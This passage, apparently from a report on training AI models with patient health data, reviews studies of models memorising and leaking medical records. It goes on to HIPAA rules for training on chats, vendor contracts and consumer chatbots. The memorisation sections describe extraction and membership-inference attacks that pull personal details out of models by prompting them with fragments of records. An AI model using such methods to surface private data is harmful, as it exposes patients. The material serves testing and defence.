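In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that works with codes for diagnoses, drugs and lab tests instead of sentences. Given the start of a patient's record, the model predicts the codes that follow. They removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition, had the model continue the record many times, and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

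The model flagged nobody when given only the patient's age, but it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition when given the first 50 codes. About 72% of the flagged patients had one, compared with 6% of all patients, although the model found only 11% of the patients who had one.

Most of this seems to be ordinary medical prediction. One patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also suspect. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They saw no relevant clue in the prompt, but heavy drinkers fall more often, so this may also be ordinary prediction.

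One way to tell memorisation from prediction is to change the patient's age and run the prompt again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model was probably relying on one person's record. In the two reported cases, of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar ages. A membership test on 10,000 samples also showed no statistically significant difference between patients in the training set and others.

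The researchers then prompted the model with diagnoses or procedures that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these prompts, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, produced worrying predictions. But each prompt comes close to naming the sensitive category it was meant to reveal, so this is weak evidence that the model memorised anyone.

The results were much worse for chat models fine-tuned on identifiable records. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned language models to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records at the Yale New Haven Health System. They then gave each model part of a training record and checked whether it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3:

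| Tokens in the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The matches before fine-tuning probably come from stock phrases, since the model is unlikely to have seen these records. The increase after fine-tuning is more worrying. At 2.29%, an attacker with about 50 tokens (a few sentences) of each record could recover text from roughly 230 of the 10,000 records. The rates for longer prompts are higher but matter less in practice, because someone who has 500 tokens of a patient's notes already knows a lot about the patient.

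Across 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues verified each one against the patient's notes. The total is the number of items, not patients, and some of the names may belong to staff, since the example given for names is a doctor's signature on a report.

The team also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found another 30 items that their detection software had missed, though 23 of these were just the patient's sex. They also found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of PHI, including 34 mentions of family relationships and 19 of substance use or similar history.

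### What makes memorisation more likely

Developers have the most direct control over repetition, the number of times a model goes through its training data. Li and colleagues saved a copy of the model after each pass. Memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Memorisation was 7.5% at the seventh pass and 11.6% by the tenth. Stopping at the most accurate version therefore avoids some memorisation but not most of it.

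Chat logs also repeat facts about the same person. Someone with a chronic illness may mention the same diagnosis, hospital and drugs in dozens of conversations, and software that removes duplicate texts would not catch this because the wording varies. The people who use a chatbot most for their health are probably the most exposed.

Rare details are risky because no general pattern can predict them, so training has to store them individually, and because they often point to one person. They don't necessarily appear without prompting. The health-record model, for example, produced rare codes less often than they occurred in its training data. But an attacker who already knows that a patient has an unusual diagnosis can put it in the prompt, and a test that only samples unprompted output would miss this attack.

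Larger models memorise more. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of Meditron, a language model trained further on medical texts. When prompted with 50 tokens from clinical guidelines, the version with 7 billion weights reproduced a 30-token passage 10.5% of the time, and the version with 70 billion did so 21.8% of the time.

A small fine-tuning set increases the risk because each record has more influence on the result, and developers typically go through a small set several times. One record in 10,000, used seven times, affects the weights far more than one chat in 100 million used once. The risk also depends on the details of the training run. The published version of PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, reproduced passages from a set of exam questions in 18.2% of cases. When Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, they got 3.0%, and they think the original developers may have trained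 for too long.

### Reward training

Reward training appears to leave much weaker traces of its own data than fine-tuning on fixed answers. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares the two on maths problems, using the open-weight model Qwen2-7B. The reward was based on a program's check of each answer, not on human ratings. After fine-tuning on fixed answers, the loss was 0.16 lower on problems in the training set than on similar problems outside it. After reward training, the gap was below 0.01. Reward training changed the loss by nearly the same amount for both groups, so an attacker could learn little from the loss about which problems were in the training set.

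Reward training can bring out information already in a model. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the failed energy company. They chose 200 employees whose addresses could not be guessed from their names and asked three open-weight models for the addresses. They then trained the models with rewards on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal information, and asked again.

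| Model | Addresses recalled before (of 200) | Addresses recalled after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 |

Each model had up to ten attempts per person. Zhang and Mireshghallah also included 100 invented employees, and the models never produced an address for any of them, so they were recalling real addresses rather than just guessing more. General knowledge scores and refusal rates hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those before release would have missed the problem.

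The experiment tested only email addresses from the Enron emails, and nobody has shown the same effect for diagnoses. Copies of those emails have circulated for years, so the models may have seen the addresses many times during their original training. A health detail from one chat would have left a much weaker trace. The result is still good reason to treat a privacy test as valid only for the version of the model tested, especially when a hospital vendor uses reward training to improve a model already tuned on patient records.

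Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably erase text a model memorised earlier either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on exam questions, then checked which passages from its earlier medical training texts it could still reproduce. For clinical guidelines, between 62% and 87% of the memorised passages were the same before and after fine-tuning, depending on the length of the prompt.

### How rare leakage is

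People who consider leakage rare can point to Lehman and colleagues, the health-record model, and the weak membership signal after reward training. They can also cite Luo and colleagues, who argue, as cited by Zhang and Mireshghallah, that some reported leaks happen because the prompt contains enough clues for the model to complete a pattern. For example, a model can guess "john.smith" from "John Smith" without having memorized anything about the person.

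This last objection is a good one, and the better experiments account for it. Zhang and Mireshghallah removed guessable addresses and also asked the models to list any addresses they knew. After reward training, DeepSeek-V3.1 listed 83 real addresses, up from 50. The Yale experiment uses a similar check, comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning.

The reassuring results come from settings unlike a modern chatbot. BERT was not built to write text, and a model that predicts medical codes has no names to repeat. The Yale experiment is much closer to what a hospital vendor would do today, because it trained a chat model for several passes on a small dataset with real identifiers. Its main weakness is that the researchers prompted the model with text from the records, which an outsider would rarely have, though someone inside the hospital or an insurer could.

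Exact matching also tends to undercount memorized data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily repeat data from both fine-tuning and reward training, and that approximate string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data the researchers could extract. The reward-training result is in some tension with the weak membership signal for that kind of training, though the two projects measured different things. A model could reveal that a 34-year-old in Millbrook takes seizure medicine during chemotherapy without repeating the question about Daniel word for word.

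For a consumer chatbot, the stored log is almost certainly a bigger risk to any one person than the trained model. Documented cases of people reading or exposing logs are easy to find, while a single chat has little effect on a model trained on millions. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand identifiable patient records is itself a serious risk because it can leak information from them, and the vendor should assume it will unless testing suggests otherwise.

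At the scale of a consumer service, a model that reproduces only a tiny share of its training conversations can still expose a number of people. In Zaman and Hoque's sample, 3.62% of ChatGPT conversations carried a high or extreme privacy risk. A training set of 100 million similar conversations would contain about 3.6 million of them. If a model could reproduce one in 100,000 of those, a hypothetical rate, it could expose about 36 conversations, most likely those with the rarest details.

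### Testing a model before release

The standard way to measure memorisation is to plant test strings, called canaries, in the training data. Carlini and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). A developer could add the sentence "The patient's reference number is 481552907" to the training set, with the nine digits chosen at random. After training, the developer calculates the model's loss on this sentence and on the same sentence with every other possible number, and ranks them from the lowest loss to the highest. The canary's exposure is:

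exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the canary ranks first, log₂(1) is 0, so its exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. An attacker could then find the number by choosing the most likely candidate. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20 bits, and the attacker would have to check 1,000 numbers instead of up to a billion.

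If the model has not memorised the canary, the canary's rank is random. Its exposure is then 1 bit or less half the time and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 10 bits. Scoring a billion sentences takes a lot of computation, so a developer may compare the canary with a random sample instead. With a sample of a million, the developer can measure exposure only up to about 20 bits.

Canaries are most useful for comparing training methods. The developer can plant some once, some five times and some twenty times, and see how many repetitions it takes for exposure to rise. A canary added before the filter for personal details mostly tests the filter, which should catch a nine-digit number easily, while one added afterwards tests the model. Neither test reveals much about a detail like "chemo in Millbrook", which is made of ordinary words and may be memorised differently.

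A fuller test would also include the attacks described above. For extraction, the developer can prompt the model with fragments of different lengths from real training records and from similar records that were not in the training set. The leakage is the difference in how much of each group's text the model reproduces. For membership inference, the developer should count the patients the test identifies at a very low false alarm rate, because a small average difference across 10,000 people can hide a few who are easy to identify. Patients with rare conditions need a separate check.

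A leak found in testing is real, and a determined attacker would probably find more. Finding no leaks is much weaker evidence that the data is safe. If a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen records and none leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 30 patients in a set of 10,000. That figure applies only to the attack the developer tried.

Whether a privacy test finds a leak can depend on the attack it uses. *Leaky Students* (2026) examines a training method in which a "student" model learns from feedback on its own answers and never receives the reference answers as training input. Tests that measured the loss on fixed reference answers could miss signs, visible in the student's generated text, that an example had been used in training. An attacker could detect these signs from the text alone, without access to the model's probabilities. A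 developer who tests only the loss could therefore approve a model that leaks this information to anyone who can chat with it.

Test results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. A company that publishes its weights lets attackers calculate the model's loss on any text and make unlimited attempts, while one that offers only a chat window can restrict both. Attackers with access to two successive versions of a model can also compare them, which a test of a single version does not cover. No test can rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Assurance against such attacks requires a limit built into the training itself, such as differential privacy.

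## When HIPAA applies and what training it permits

Whether a developer may train a model on patients' chats is a separate question from how much the model leaks. In the United States, it depends first on HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in December 2000 and modified in August 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). Because the rule predates today's chatbots, anyone training on protected health information (PHI) must rely on a permission written for other activities.

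### The test in order

Section 164.502(a) of the rule starts from a prohibition. A covered entity or business associate may not use or disclose PHI unless the rule permits or requires it. That gives a developer four questions to answer, in this order:

1. Is the organisation that holds the chats a covered entity or a business associate? If it is neither, HIPAA does not restrict the training.
2. Are the chats PHI? Properly de-identified chats are not, and the prohibition no longer applies to them.
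3. Is the training a use or a disclosure? Under section 160.103, a use happens inside the organisation that holds the information, and a disclosure releases it to someone outside.
4. Which permission covers that use or disclosure?

One project can involve several uses and disclosures. If the Ohio hospital tunes a model on its own computers, that is a use. If it sends the chats to its vendor for tuning, that is a disclosure to a business associate, which section 164.502(e) allows once they have a suitable contract. The vendor's training run is then a use by the vendor.

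Releasing the tuned model is harder to classify because the weights are not a copy of the chats, yet the Yale researchers recovered names and dates from a model tuned on patient records. A vendor that gives other hospitals a model that can reproduce the message about Daniel has arguably disclosed his PHI to them. It is safer to treat a model tuned on identifiable chats as PHI until testing gives good reason not to.

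### The hospital's own operations

Section 164.506(c)(1) lets a covered entity use PHI for its own treatment, payment and health care operations without asking the patient. Treatment means care for individual patients, so improving software for future patients fits better under operations.

Section 164.501 defines health care operations as a list of activities, each of which must relate to the functions that make the organisation a covered entity. Model training is not on the list. The nearest entries are quality assessment and improvement, and customer service, which comes under general administration. Tuning a portal assistant so that it stops giving vague answers about medicines fits fairly naturally under quality improvement.

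The quality improvement entry excludes studies whose primary purpose is to obtain generalisable knowledge. It covers a hospital that tunes its assistant and measures whether complaints fall. If the hospital mainly aims to discover and publish how language models should answer cancer patients, it is doing research and needs a different permission.

The hospital also can't use this permission to collect training data for other hospitals. Under section 164.506(c)(4), it may disclose PHI for another covered entity's operations only if both have or had a relationship with the patient, the PHI relates to that relationship, and the purpose falls within certain parts of the definition of operations, such as quality improvement. Two hospitals that both treated Daniel could share some information about him, but they could not pool all their chats on that basis.

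Section 164.522(a) lets Daniel ask the hospital not to use his information for operations, but the hospital can normally refuse. A hospital can choose to offer patients an opt-out from training, but must then honour it.

HHS published changes to this part of the rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply, Gayed notes in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (2026). The old definition of health care operations applies until the changes take effect in January.

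The revision to the definition concerns care coordination. The existing text lists case management and care coordination after "population-based activities", and many covered entities took this to exclude coordinating an individual patient's care, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2020). HHS proposed to include coordination for both individuals and populations when a health plan does the work, and Gayed reports that the final rule clarifies the point. An insurer that tunes an assistant for its case managers may find it slightly easier to classify the tuning as operations. The change makes little difference to the Ohio hospital, which could already rely on quality improvement.

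The final rule also adds section 164.506(c)(6), which lets covered entities disclose PHI to social services agencies, community organisations and similar third parties without the patient's authorisation. The disclosure has to be for coordinating an individual's care. Training a model on patients' PHI does not coordinate their care, so the provision does not permit disclosure for training, even if an AI company counts as a similar third party.

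### The minimum necessary

Even when HIPAA permits a use of PHI, section 164.502(b) requires reasonable efforts to limit the PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Under section 164.514(d), an organisation may not use a patient's entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. The minimum necessary requirement applies to training as health care operations, but not to disclosures to a provider for treatment or to uses or disclosures the patient has authorised.

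The purpose of training on the message about Daniel might be to teach the assistant how to answer questions about taking seizure medicine during chemotherapy. That requires the two treatments and perhaps his age, but not his name, the town or the date. The hospital would struggle to justify leaving them in when software can easily replace them.

The number of chats matters as well as the detail in each. A hospital could tune one model on 5,000 chats and another on 50,000, then compare them on the same test questions. If the second model is no better, the hospital has no good reason to use the other 45,000. The comparison costs little and produces the sort of record an investigator would ask for.

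HHS's proposal also included an exception to the minimum necessary requirement for care coordination and case management, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. The exception applied to activities "with respect to an individual", so it would not cover training on thousands of people's chats.

### Asking the patient

A signed authorisation under section 164.508 can permit training that no other permission covers, including training a vendor's commercial product. It has to describe the information and each purpose specifically, name who will disclose and receive the information, give an expiry date or event, and tell the patient about the right to revoke the authorisation. A line in a patient portal's terms of use about "improving our services" would not meet these requirements.

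A hospital generally cannot make treatment conditional on the patient signing an authorisation. The patient can revoke an authorisation in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital has already acted on it. A hospital that has finished a training run could argue that it has already acted on the authorisation, but that would not entitle it to use the same chat in the next run.

Authorisation is hard to obtain for messages about other people. Daniel's sibling typed the question, but the PHI is Daniel's, and he is an adult. The sibling can sign for him only as his personal representative, which normally requires legal authority to make his health care decisions. A pop-up asking the logged-in portal user for permission would therefore collect the wrong person's signature. The hospital would have to contact Daniel, who may not know that his sibling asked.

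### Research

HIPAA's Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university hospital's study of whether tuning a model on patient questions makes its answers safer clearly qualifies. A company's product development does not qualify just because the company calls it research, particularly if it plans to keep the results to itself.

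Researchers usually need authorisation from each patient, but section 164.512(i) lets an institutional review board or a privacy board waive it. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the PHI. To show minimal risk, the researchers need an adequate plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, and written assurances that nobody will reuse the PHI for other purposes, with narrow exceptions.

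The second finding is easy to support for old chats, because contacting 50,000 portal users is rarely practicable. The third is harder to support, because researchers do not need the PHI if the model learns just as well from chats without names and dates. The assurance about reuse is also hard to reconcile with model training, since a model that has memorised patients' details carries them into every later product built on it. A careful board would therefore ask who will receive the model's weights as well as the data.

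Researchers don't need the board's waiver if they use a limited data set under section 164.514(e). This is PHI without 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and record numbers, for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Towns, dates and ages can stay. The recipient has to sign a data use agreement promising, among other things, not to identify or contact the people in the data.

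The message about Daniel could go into a limited data set once the hospital has removed his name and his sibling's account details. It would then read: "My brother, 34, starts chemo at the hospital in Millbrook on 3 March. Can he keep taking his seizure medicine?" Someone who knows the family would still recognise him immediately. A limited data set is still PHI, so the minimum necessary requirement applies and the recipient cannot treat it as de-identified. The recipient can use it only for research, public health or health care operations.

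| Permission | What the hospital needs | Main limit for training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health care operations | No signature or board approval | The activity has to be the hospital's own |
| Authorisation | A specific, signed form from the person the PHI is about | The user who typed the message may be someone else |
| Research under a waiver | Approval from a review board or privacy board | The project has to be research and need the PHI |
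| Limited data set | A data use agreement with the recipient | Research, public health or operations only |

### Selling chats

Section 164.502(a)(5) forbids selling PHI without an authorisation that tells the patient about the payment. A sale is a disclosure for which the covered entity or business associate receives remuneration, directly or indirectly, from or on behalf of the recipient. In its 2013 revision of the rules, HHS explained that remuneration includes benefits other than money. If the vendor offers the Ohio hospital a 20% discount for letting it train its own product on the portal's chats, the discount is probably remuneration.

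The exceptions to HIPAA's restrictions on selling health information include disclosures for treatment and payments to a business associate for work it does for the hospital. In research, the recipient may pay only a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data. A hospital that pays a vendor to run and tune its assistant, as is usual, is therefore not selling data. The arrangement may become a sale if the vendor gives the hospital money or something else of value in return for the data.

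A patient's 2019 lawsuit against Google and the University of Chicago tested this. The university's medical center had given Google patient records for research on predictive models and received a licence to use the resulting models. The records had no names but included dates and free-text notes. In 2020 the district court accepted that such a licence could be remuneration, but dismissed the case on other grounds. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because the patient had not shown any concrete harm. Hospitals that accept free or discounted access to a model trained on their data should still take the district court's view of the licence seriously.

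### What a vendor may do

Section 164.502(a)(3) lets a business associate use the PHI it receives only as its contract or another law allows. Under section 164.504(e), the contract cannot authorise anything the hospital itself may not do, with two exceptions. HHS can penalise a vendor directly for going beyond these limits.

One exception is data aggregation, which lets a vendor combine PHI from several clients for analyses that relate to those clients' own health care operations. For example, the vendor could compare how often its assistant fails to answer medication questions at 40 hospitals and tell each hospital how it ranks.

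The other exception, in section 164.504(e)(4), lets the contract permit uses that are necessary for the vendor's own proper management and administration or for its legal responsibilities. Keeping records for an audit or investigating a security incident would qualify. A vendor can rely on either exception only if its contract expressly allows it.

Vendors and hospitals can reasonably disagree about whether these provisions let a vendor train its general product on identifiable chats. The rule does not define "proper management and administration", and a software company can argue that improving its software is a core part of managing its business. It can also argue that each hospital benefits because its patients use the improved assistant. On this view, training one model on 40 hospitals' chats is also data aggregation, since it improves the quality of service at all 40.

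The arguments on the other side are stronger. The exception covers only uses necessary for management and administration, and a vendor can run its company without training on patients' messages. If the exception covered product development, it would cover almost anything a vendor wanted to do, and the limit in section 164.504(e) would mean little. The separate exception for data aggregation would also be largely redundant. The rule limits aggregation to analyses for the clients whose data the vendor combined, so selling the model to a 41st hospital goes beyond it.

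Some activities fall in between. If a vendor reads a failed chat to fix a bug that affects the Ohio hospital, it is providing the service, even if other clients get the same fix. Testing a new version on the hospital's chats before giving it to that hospital is similar. Training shared weights on the chats is different because information about the patients may stay in the product. A vendor should assume that a broad reading of "management and administration" is not enough to permit that training. A hospital should not treat a contract clause that lets the vendor use PHI "to improve our products" as proof that the use is lawful, because a contract cannot permit uses that HIPAA prohibits.

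### De-identifying chats for the vendor's own use

The clearest way for a vendor to use chats to improve a general product is to de-identify them first. HIPAA accepts either removing a fixed list of identifiers or having an expert assess the risk of re-identification. Under section 164.502(d), the Privacy Rule no longer applies to data that meet either standard, so the vendor can train on them for its own purposes.

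But the vendor needs the hospital's permission to de-identify the data. According to HHS guidance on health information organisations, which exchange records between providers, de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI, so a business associate can do it only if its agreement authorises it. The hospital can give that permission even if it will never use the de-identified data itself.

A short clause in a hospital's standard agreement may give the vendor a right to de-identify and keep every conversation in the hospital's portal, with no limit on later uses. Before signing, the hospital should settle which de-identification method the vendor will use, who will check the results on free text, whether the vendor may pass the data on, and whether it promises not to re-identify anyone. The contract should also cover chats that turn out not to have been properly de-identified, because these were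 PHI all along and any training on them needed its own permission.

*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule includes an extended transition period for changing qualifying business associate agreements. Many hospitals will be revising these contracts anyway, so they can add specific terms on AI training at the same time.

### Three cases

#### An assistant tuned for one hospital

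The Ohio hospital asks its vendor to tune the portal assistant on the hospital's own chats, and nobody else will use the tuned model. The hospital can treat this as health care operations under HIPAA, because it is improving its own service to patients.

The vendor's contract must still permit the tuning. A clause that lets the vendor use PHI "to provide the services" may be enough if the services include tuning, but it is better to name tuning explicitly. If the vendor rents computing power or a base model from another company that will handle the chats, that company needs its own business associate agreement with the same restrictions.

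The vendor should then take out the details the assistant does not need. It also has to keep the tuned model separate. If its engineers later copy the weights into the version they offer to everyone, that use is no longer part of the hospital's operations.

This is the easiest of the three cases, and the hospital does not need Daniel's permission. It should still test the model before release, because HIPAA allows the training but not a later disclosure of Daniel's treatment to another patient who types a similar question.

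#### A product for all the vendor's clients

Now suppose the vendor wants to train its general assistant on the same chats and sell it to hospitals across the country. This activity is mainly the vendor's own. The Ohio hospital could not claim that building a commercial product for other hospitals is part of its health care operations, so it cannot authorise the training on that basis.

Data aggregation would support a narrower project. The vendor could analyse all its clients' chats, find that the assistant handles questions about drug interactions badly, and report this to the clients. It could then write new training examples on that topic without copying from any patient's message. That would give it much of the benefit of training on the chats, and the training set would contain no PHI.

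If the vendor needs the real conversations, de-identifying them is the practical option, provided each hospital's contract allows it. Under the list-based method, the vendor would have to remove the town and the date as well as the name "Daniel". If it can't de-identify the chats reliably, it needs authorisation from each person they are about, and it would have no easy way to reach people like Daniel. A research waiver is a poor fit for a product the vendor intends to sell.

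One contract that forbids this use is a problem for the whole pool. A vendor's forty hospital clients may have signed slightly different agreements over several years, so the vendor has to record which client each chat came from and check that client's terms before adding the chat to the pool. If it discovers after training that one hospital's contract forbade this use, it cannot simply remove that hospital's chats from the model.

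#### A doctor's notes in a consumer chatbot

A doctor at the hospital pastes Daniel's notes into a personal account with a consumer chatbot and asks for a summary. The hospital has no agreement with the chatbot company. Even if the doctor is trying to help with treatment, the hospital needs a business associate agreement before it can give PHI to an outside company that processes it on the hospital's behalf. Pasting the notes is therefore very likely an impermissible disclosure, even if the company never trains on them.

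Under section 164.402, the hospital has to presume that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the PHI has been compromised. It has to consider at least four factors: what information was involved, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. Names with cancer treatment and dates would count heavily toward a breach. Turning off training and deleting the chat the same day would help with the last factor, particularly if the company confirmed the deletion.

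If the hospital cannot show a low probability that the information was compromised, it has to tell Daniel without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital also has to notify HHS within that period. The Johns Hopkins worker's upload in October 2026 affected more than six times that many people.

It is less clear whether the chatbot company is a business associate. Under HHS's guidance on cloud services, a company that stores PHI for a covered entity is a business associate even without a contract. But that guidance concerns companies that a covered entity has engaged, and it is not obvious that a doctor using a personal account has engaged the company for the hospital. If the company is not a business associate, HIPAA does not stop it from training on the notes, and whether it can depends on the account's settings.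 The hospital would then be legally responsible but have no control over the data.

The summary could have been lawful if the doctor had used an account that the hospital provided under a business associate agreement. Offering an approved AI tool is therefore probably more effective than banning AI tools, since doctors who want summaries will otherwise get them elsewhere.

### The Office for Civil Rights on AI

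HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the Privacy Rule. It made its most direct statement on training data in January 2025, when it proposed an update to the Security Rule, the part of HIPAA on safeguards for electronic PHI. OCR wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation maintains. It also proposed that organisations list the AI software that handles electronic PHI and include it in their risk analysis.

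The statement covers models as well as datasets, so a vendor cannot assume that its obligations end when it deletes the training files. But the statement appears in the explanation of a proposal about security, and it does not settle when an organisation may train on PHI.

The proposal is still not law. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports that OCR has put off the final rule until July 2027 but may still go ahead with it in some form. The existing Security Rule already requires an accurate and thorough risk analysis, so a hospital that tunes a model on PHI without assessing the risks already risks enforcement.

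OCR also wrote to health care organisations in January 2025 about discrimination by AI and other tools that support decisions about patients. The letter concerned section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act rather than HIPAA. It is relevant to what a tuned model does, but does not authorise training one.

OCR's main regulatory work on privacy in 2026 was the November rule. GAO reports that HHS described the rule's aims as better access for patients and easier sharing for care coordination. The arguments about vendors' products therefore still depend on wording that is more than a decade old.

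An older enforcement case shows how OCR treats missing business associate agreements. In 2016, Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina agreed to pay $750,000 after giving a company x-ray films and related information for 17,300 patients without such an agreement. The company was going to convert the images to electronic form in exchange for the silver in the films. A chatbot vendor that offers a cheap service in return for training data proposes a similar exchange, but the training data, unlike the silver, contains patient information.

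In 2018, Pagosa Springs Medical Center in Colorado agreed to pay $111,400. A former employee still had access to its online scheduling calendar, and the hospital had no business associate agreement with Google, which supplied the calendar. Hospitals have used ordinary web tools without this agreement, as the doctor in the third case does with a chatbot.

OCR also pursues vendors. In August 2025, the accounting firm BST & Co. CPAs, a business associate, agreed to pay $175,000 after a ransomware attack revealed that it had not done a proper risk analysis. None of these cases was about training, but a missing contract and a missing risk analysis are the violations an investigator could most easily prove against an AI project.

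### Lawsuits over AI note-taking tools

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, so they sue under other laws. Some have sued over AI note-taking tools because the tools record what patients say in the examination room. The tools turn the recordings into draft notes for the doctor, and their vendors end up with audio and text that would be valuable for training.

In November 2025, a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. He alleged that his doctor had used an Abridge tool to record his appointment without his consent, and that his medical record wrongly stated that he had agreed. He sued under California's laws on recording confidential conversations and on medical confidentiality. A hospital could have a valid business associate agreement with the vendor and still face these claims, because HIPAA's permission for health care operations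 does not replace a state's requirement for consent to a recording.

A vendor's right to train on recordings can strengthen a wiretapping claim. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about AI software for customer service calls, a federal judge in California declined to dismiss such a claim in February 2025. The judge found it sufficient at that stage that Google had the capability to use the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it had done so. Other courts have asked instead whether the vendor actually used the data for its own purposes. Under the first approach, a contract that reserves a right to train could create liability even if the vendor never uses it, so a hospital in California has good reason to remove the clause.

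Ohio law allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, so a claim like the one against Sharp would be harder to bring there. But Ohio patients can sue over the unauthorised disclosure of medical information. The Ohio Supreme Court recognised this right in *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999), after a hospital gave its patient registration forms to a law firm, and held in 2020 that HIPAA does not displace such claims. If the Ohio hospital let its vendor train a commercial product on the message about Daniel without a valid permission, Daniel could try to sue even if OCR never investigated.

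## Consumer chatbots that HIPAA does not cover

When Daniel's sibling types the question into a general chatbot instead of the hospital's portal, the chatbot's company does not need any of the Privacy Rule's permissions to train on it. The company is limited mostly by its own promises, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce, and by state laws, which vary widely.

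### How health information leaves HIPAA

Because a consumer chatbot company does not receive a user's message on a hospital's behalf, HIPAA does not protect that message, even if a hospital portal's log contains the same words.

Hospital records can also lose HIPAA protection. Patients have a right under HIPAA to copies of their own records, but a copy that the hospital sends them is no longer subject to HIPAA (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*). If a patient has the hospital send his oncology notes to an app that answers questions about them, the hospital must still protect its own copy, but HIPAA doesn't cover the app company's identical copy. Under 2019 HHS guidance, a hospital generally can't refuse such a request because it distrusts the app, and it isn't responsible for what the app does with the records afterwards.

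HIPAA does cover an app that a developer runs on the hospital's behalf, because that developer is a business associate. One technology company can offer both kinds of service, so Daniel can't tell from the company's name alone whether HIPAA protects him.

| Where Daniel's information is | Does HIPAA apply? | What limits training on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital's own records | Yes | The Privacy Rule |
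| The portal assistant | Yes | The Privacy Rule and the vendor's contract |
| An app to which Daniel sent his records | No | The app's promises, FTC enforcement and state law |
| An ordinary chat that his sibling started | No | The sibling's training setting, FTC enforcement and state law |

Washington and several other states limit what companies outside HIPAA can do with health data. Johnson overlooks these limits when writing that such companies can do what they like with the data as long as they follow their own privacy policies, although that is close to the truth for a user in Ohio.

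### Transfers to health apps under the November 2026 rule

The Privacy Rule changes that HHS published in November 2026 will probably move more records out of HIPAA. Pennic reports that they define a "personal health application" as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. Examples include the tools in Medicare's app library.

Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, a patient's right of access includes receiving electronic records through such an app, if the hospital can produce them in the form the app uses. Kristen Valdes, who runs b.well, a company that connects patients' records to apps, calls this a "first party request".

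The label affects what a hospital can charge. In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal court held that HIPAA's fee limits apply when patients ask for their own copies, but not to requests to send records to a third party. The new rule treats a request through the app as a patient's request for their own copy. Gayed reports that a hospital may not charge for records a patient gets through a portal or a personal health app. The hospital must respond within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing. It also can't require a burdensome identity check when an easier one is practicable.

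Easier transfers will help some families a great deal. Valdes described using more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease, and although b.well stands to gain from the change, the problem is real. But each transfer creates a detailed copy of someone's medical history that HIPAA does not protect. HHS can't restrict what the app does with that copy, because HIPAA doesn't cover the app company. The effect on the number of transfers may not be visible until after the July 2027 compliance date.

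Daniel's sibling could not use the new right to get Daniel's notes, because that right belongs to Daniel or his personal representative. But the sibling can still type what Daniel has told the family into any chatbot.

### The health products launched in 2026

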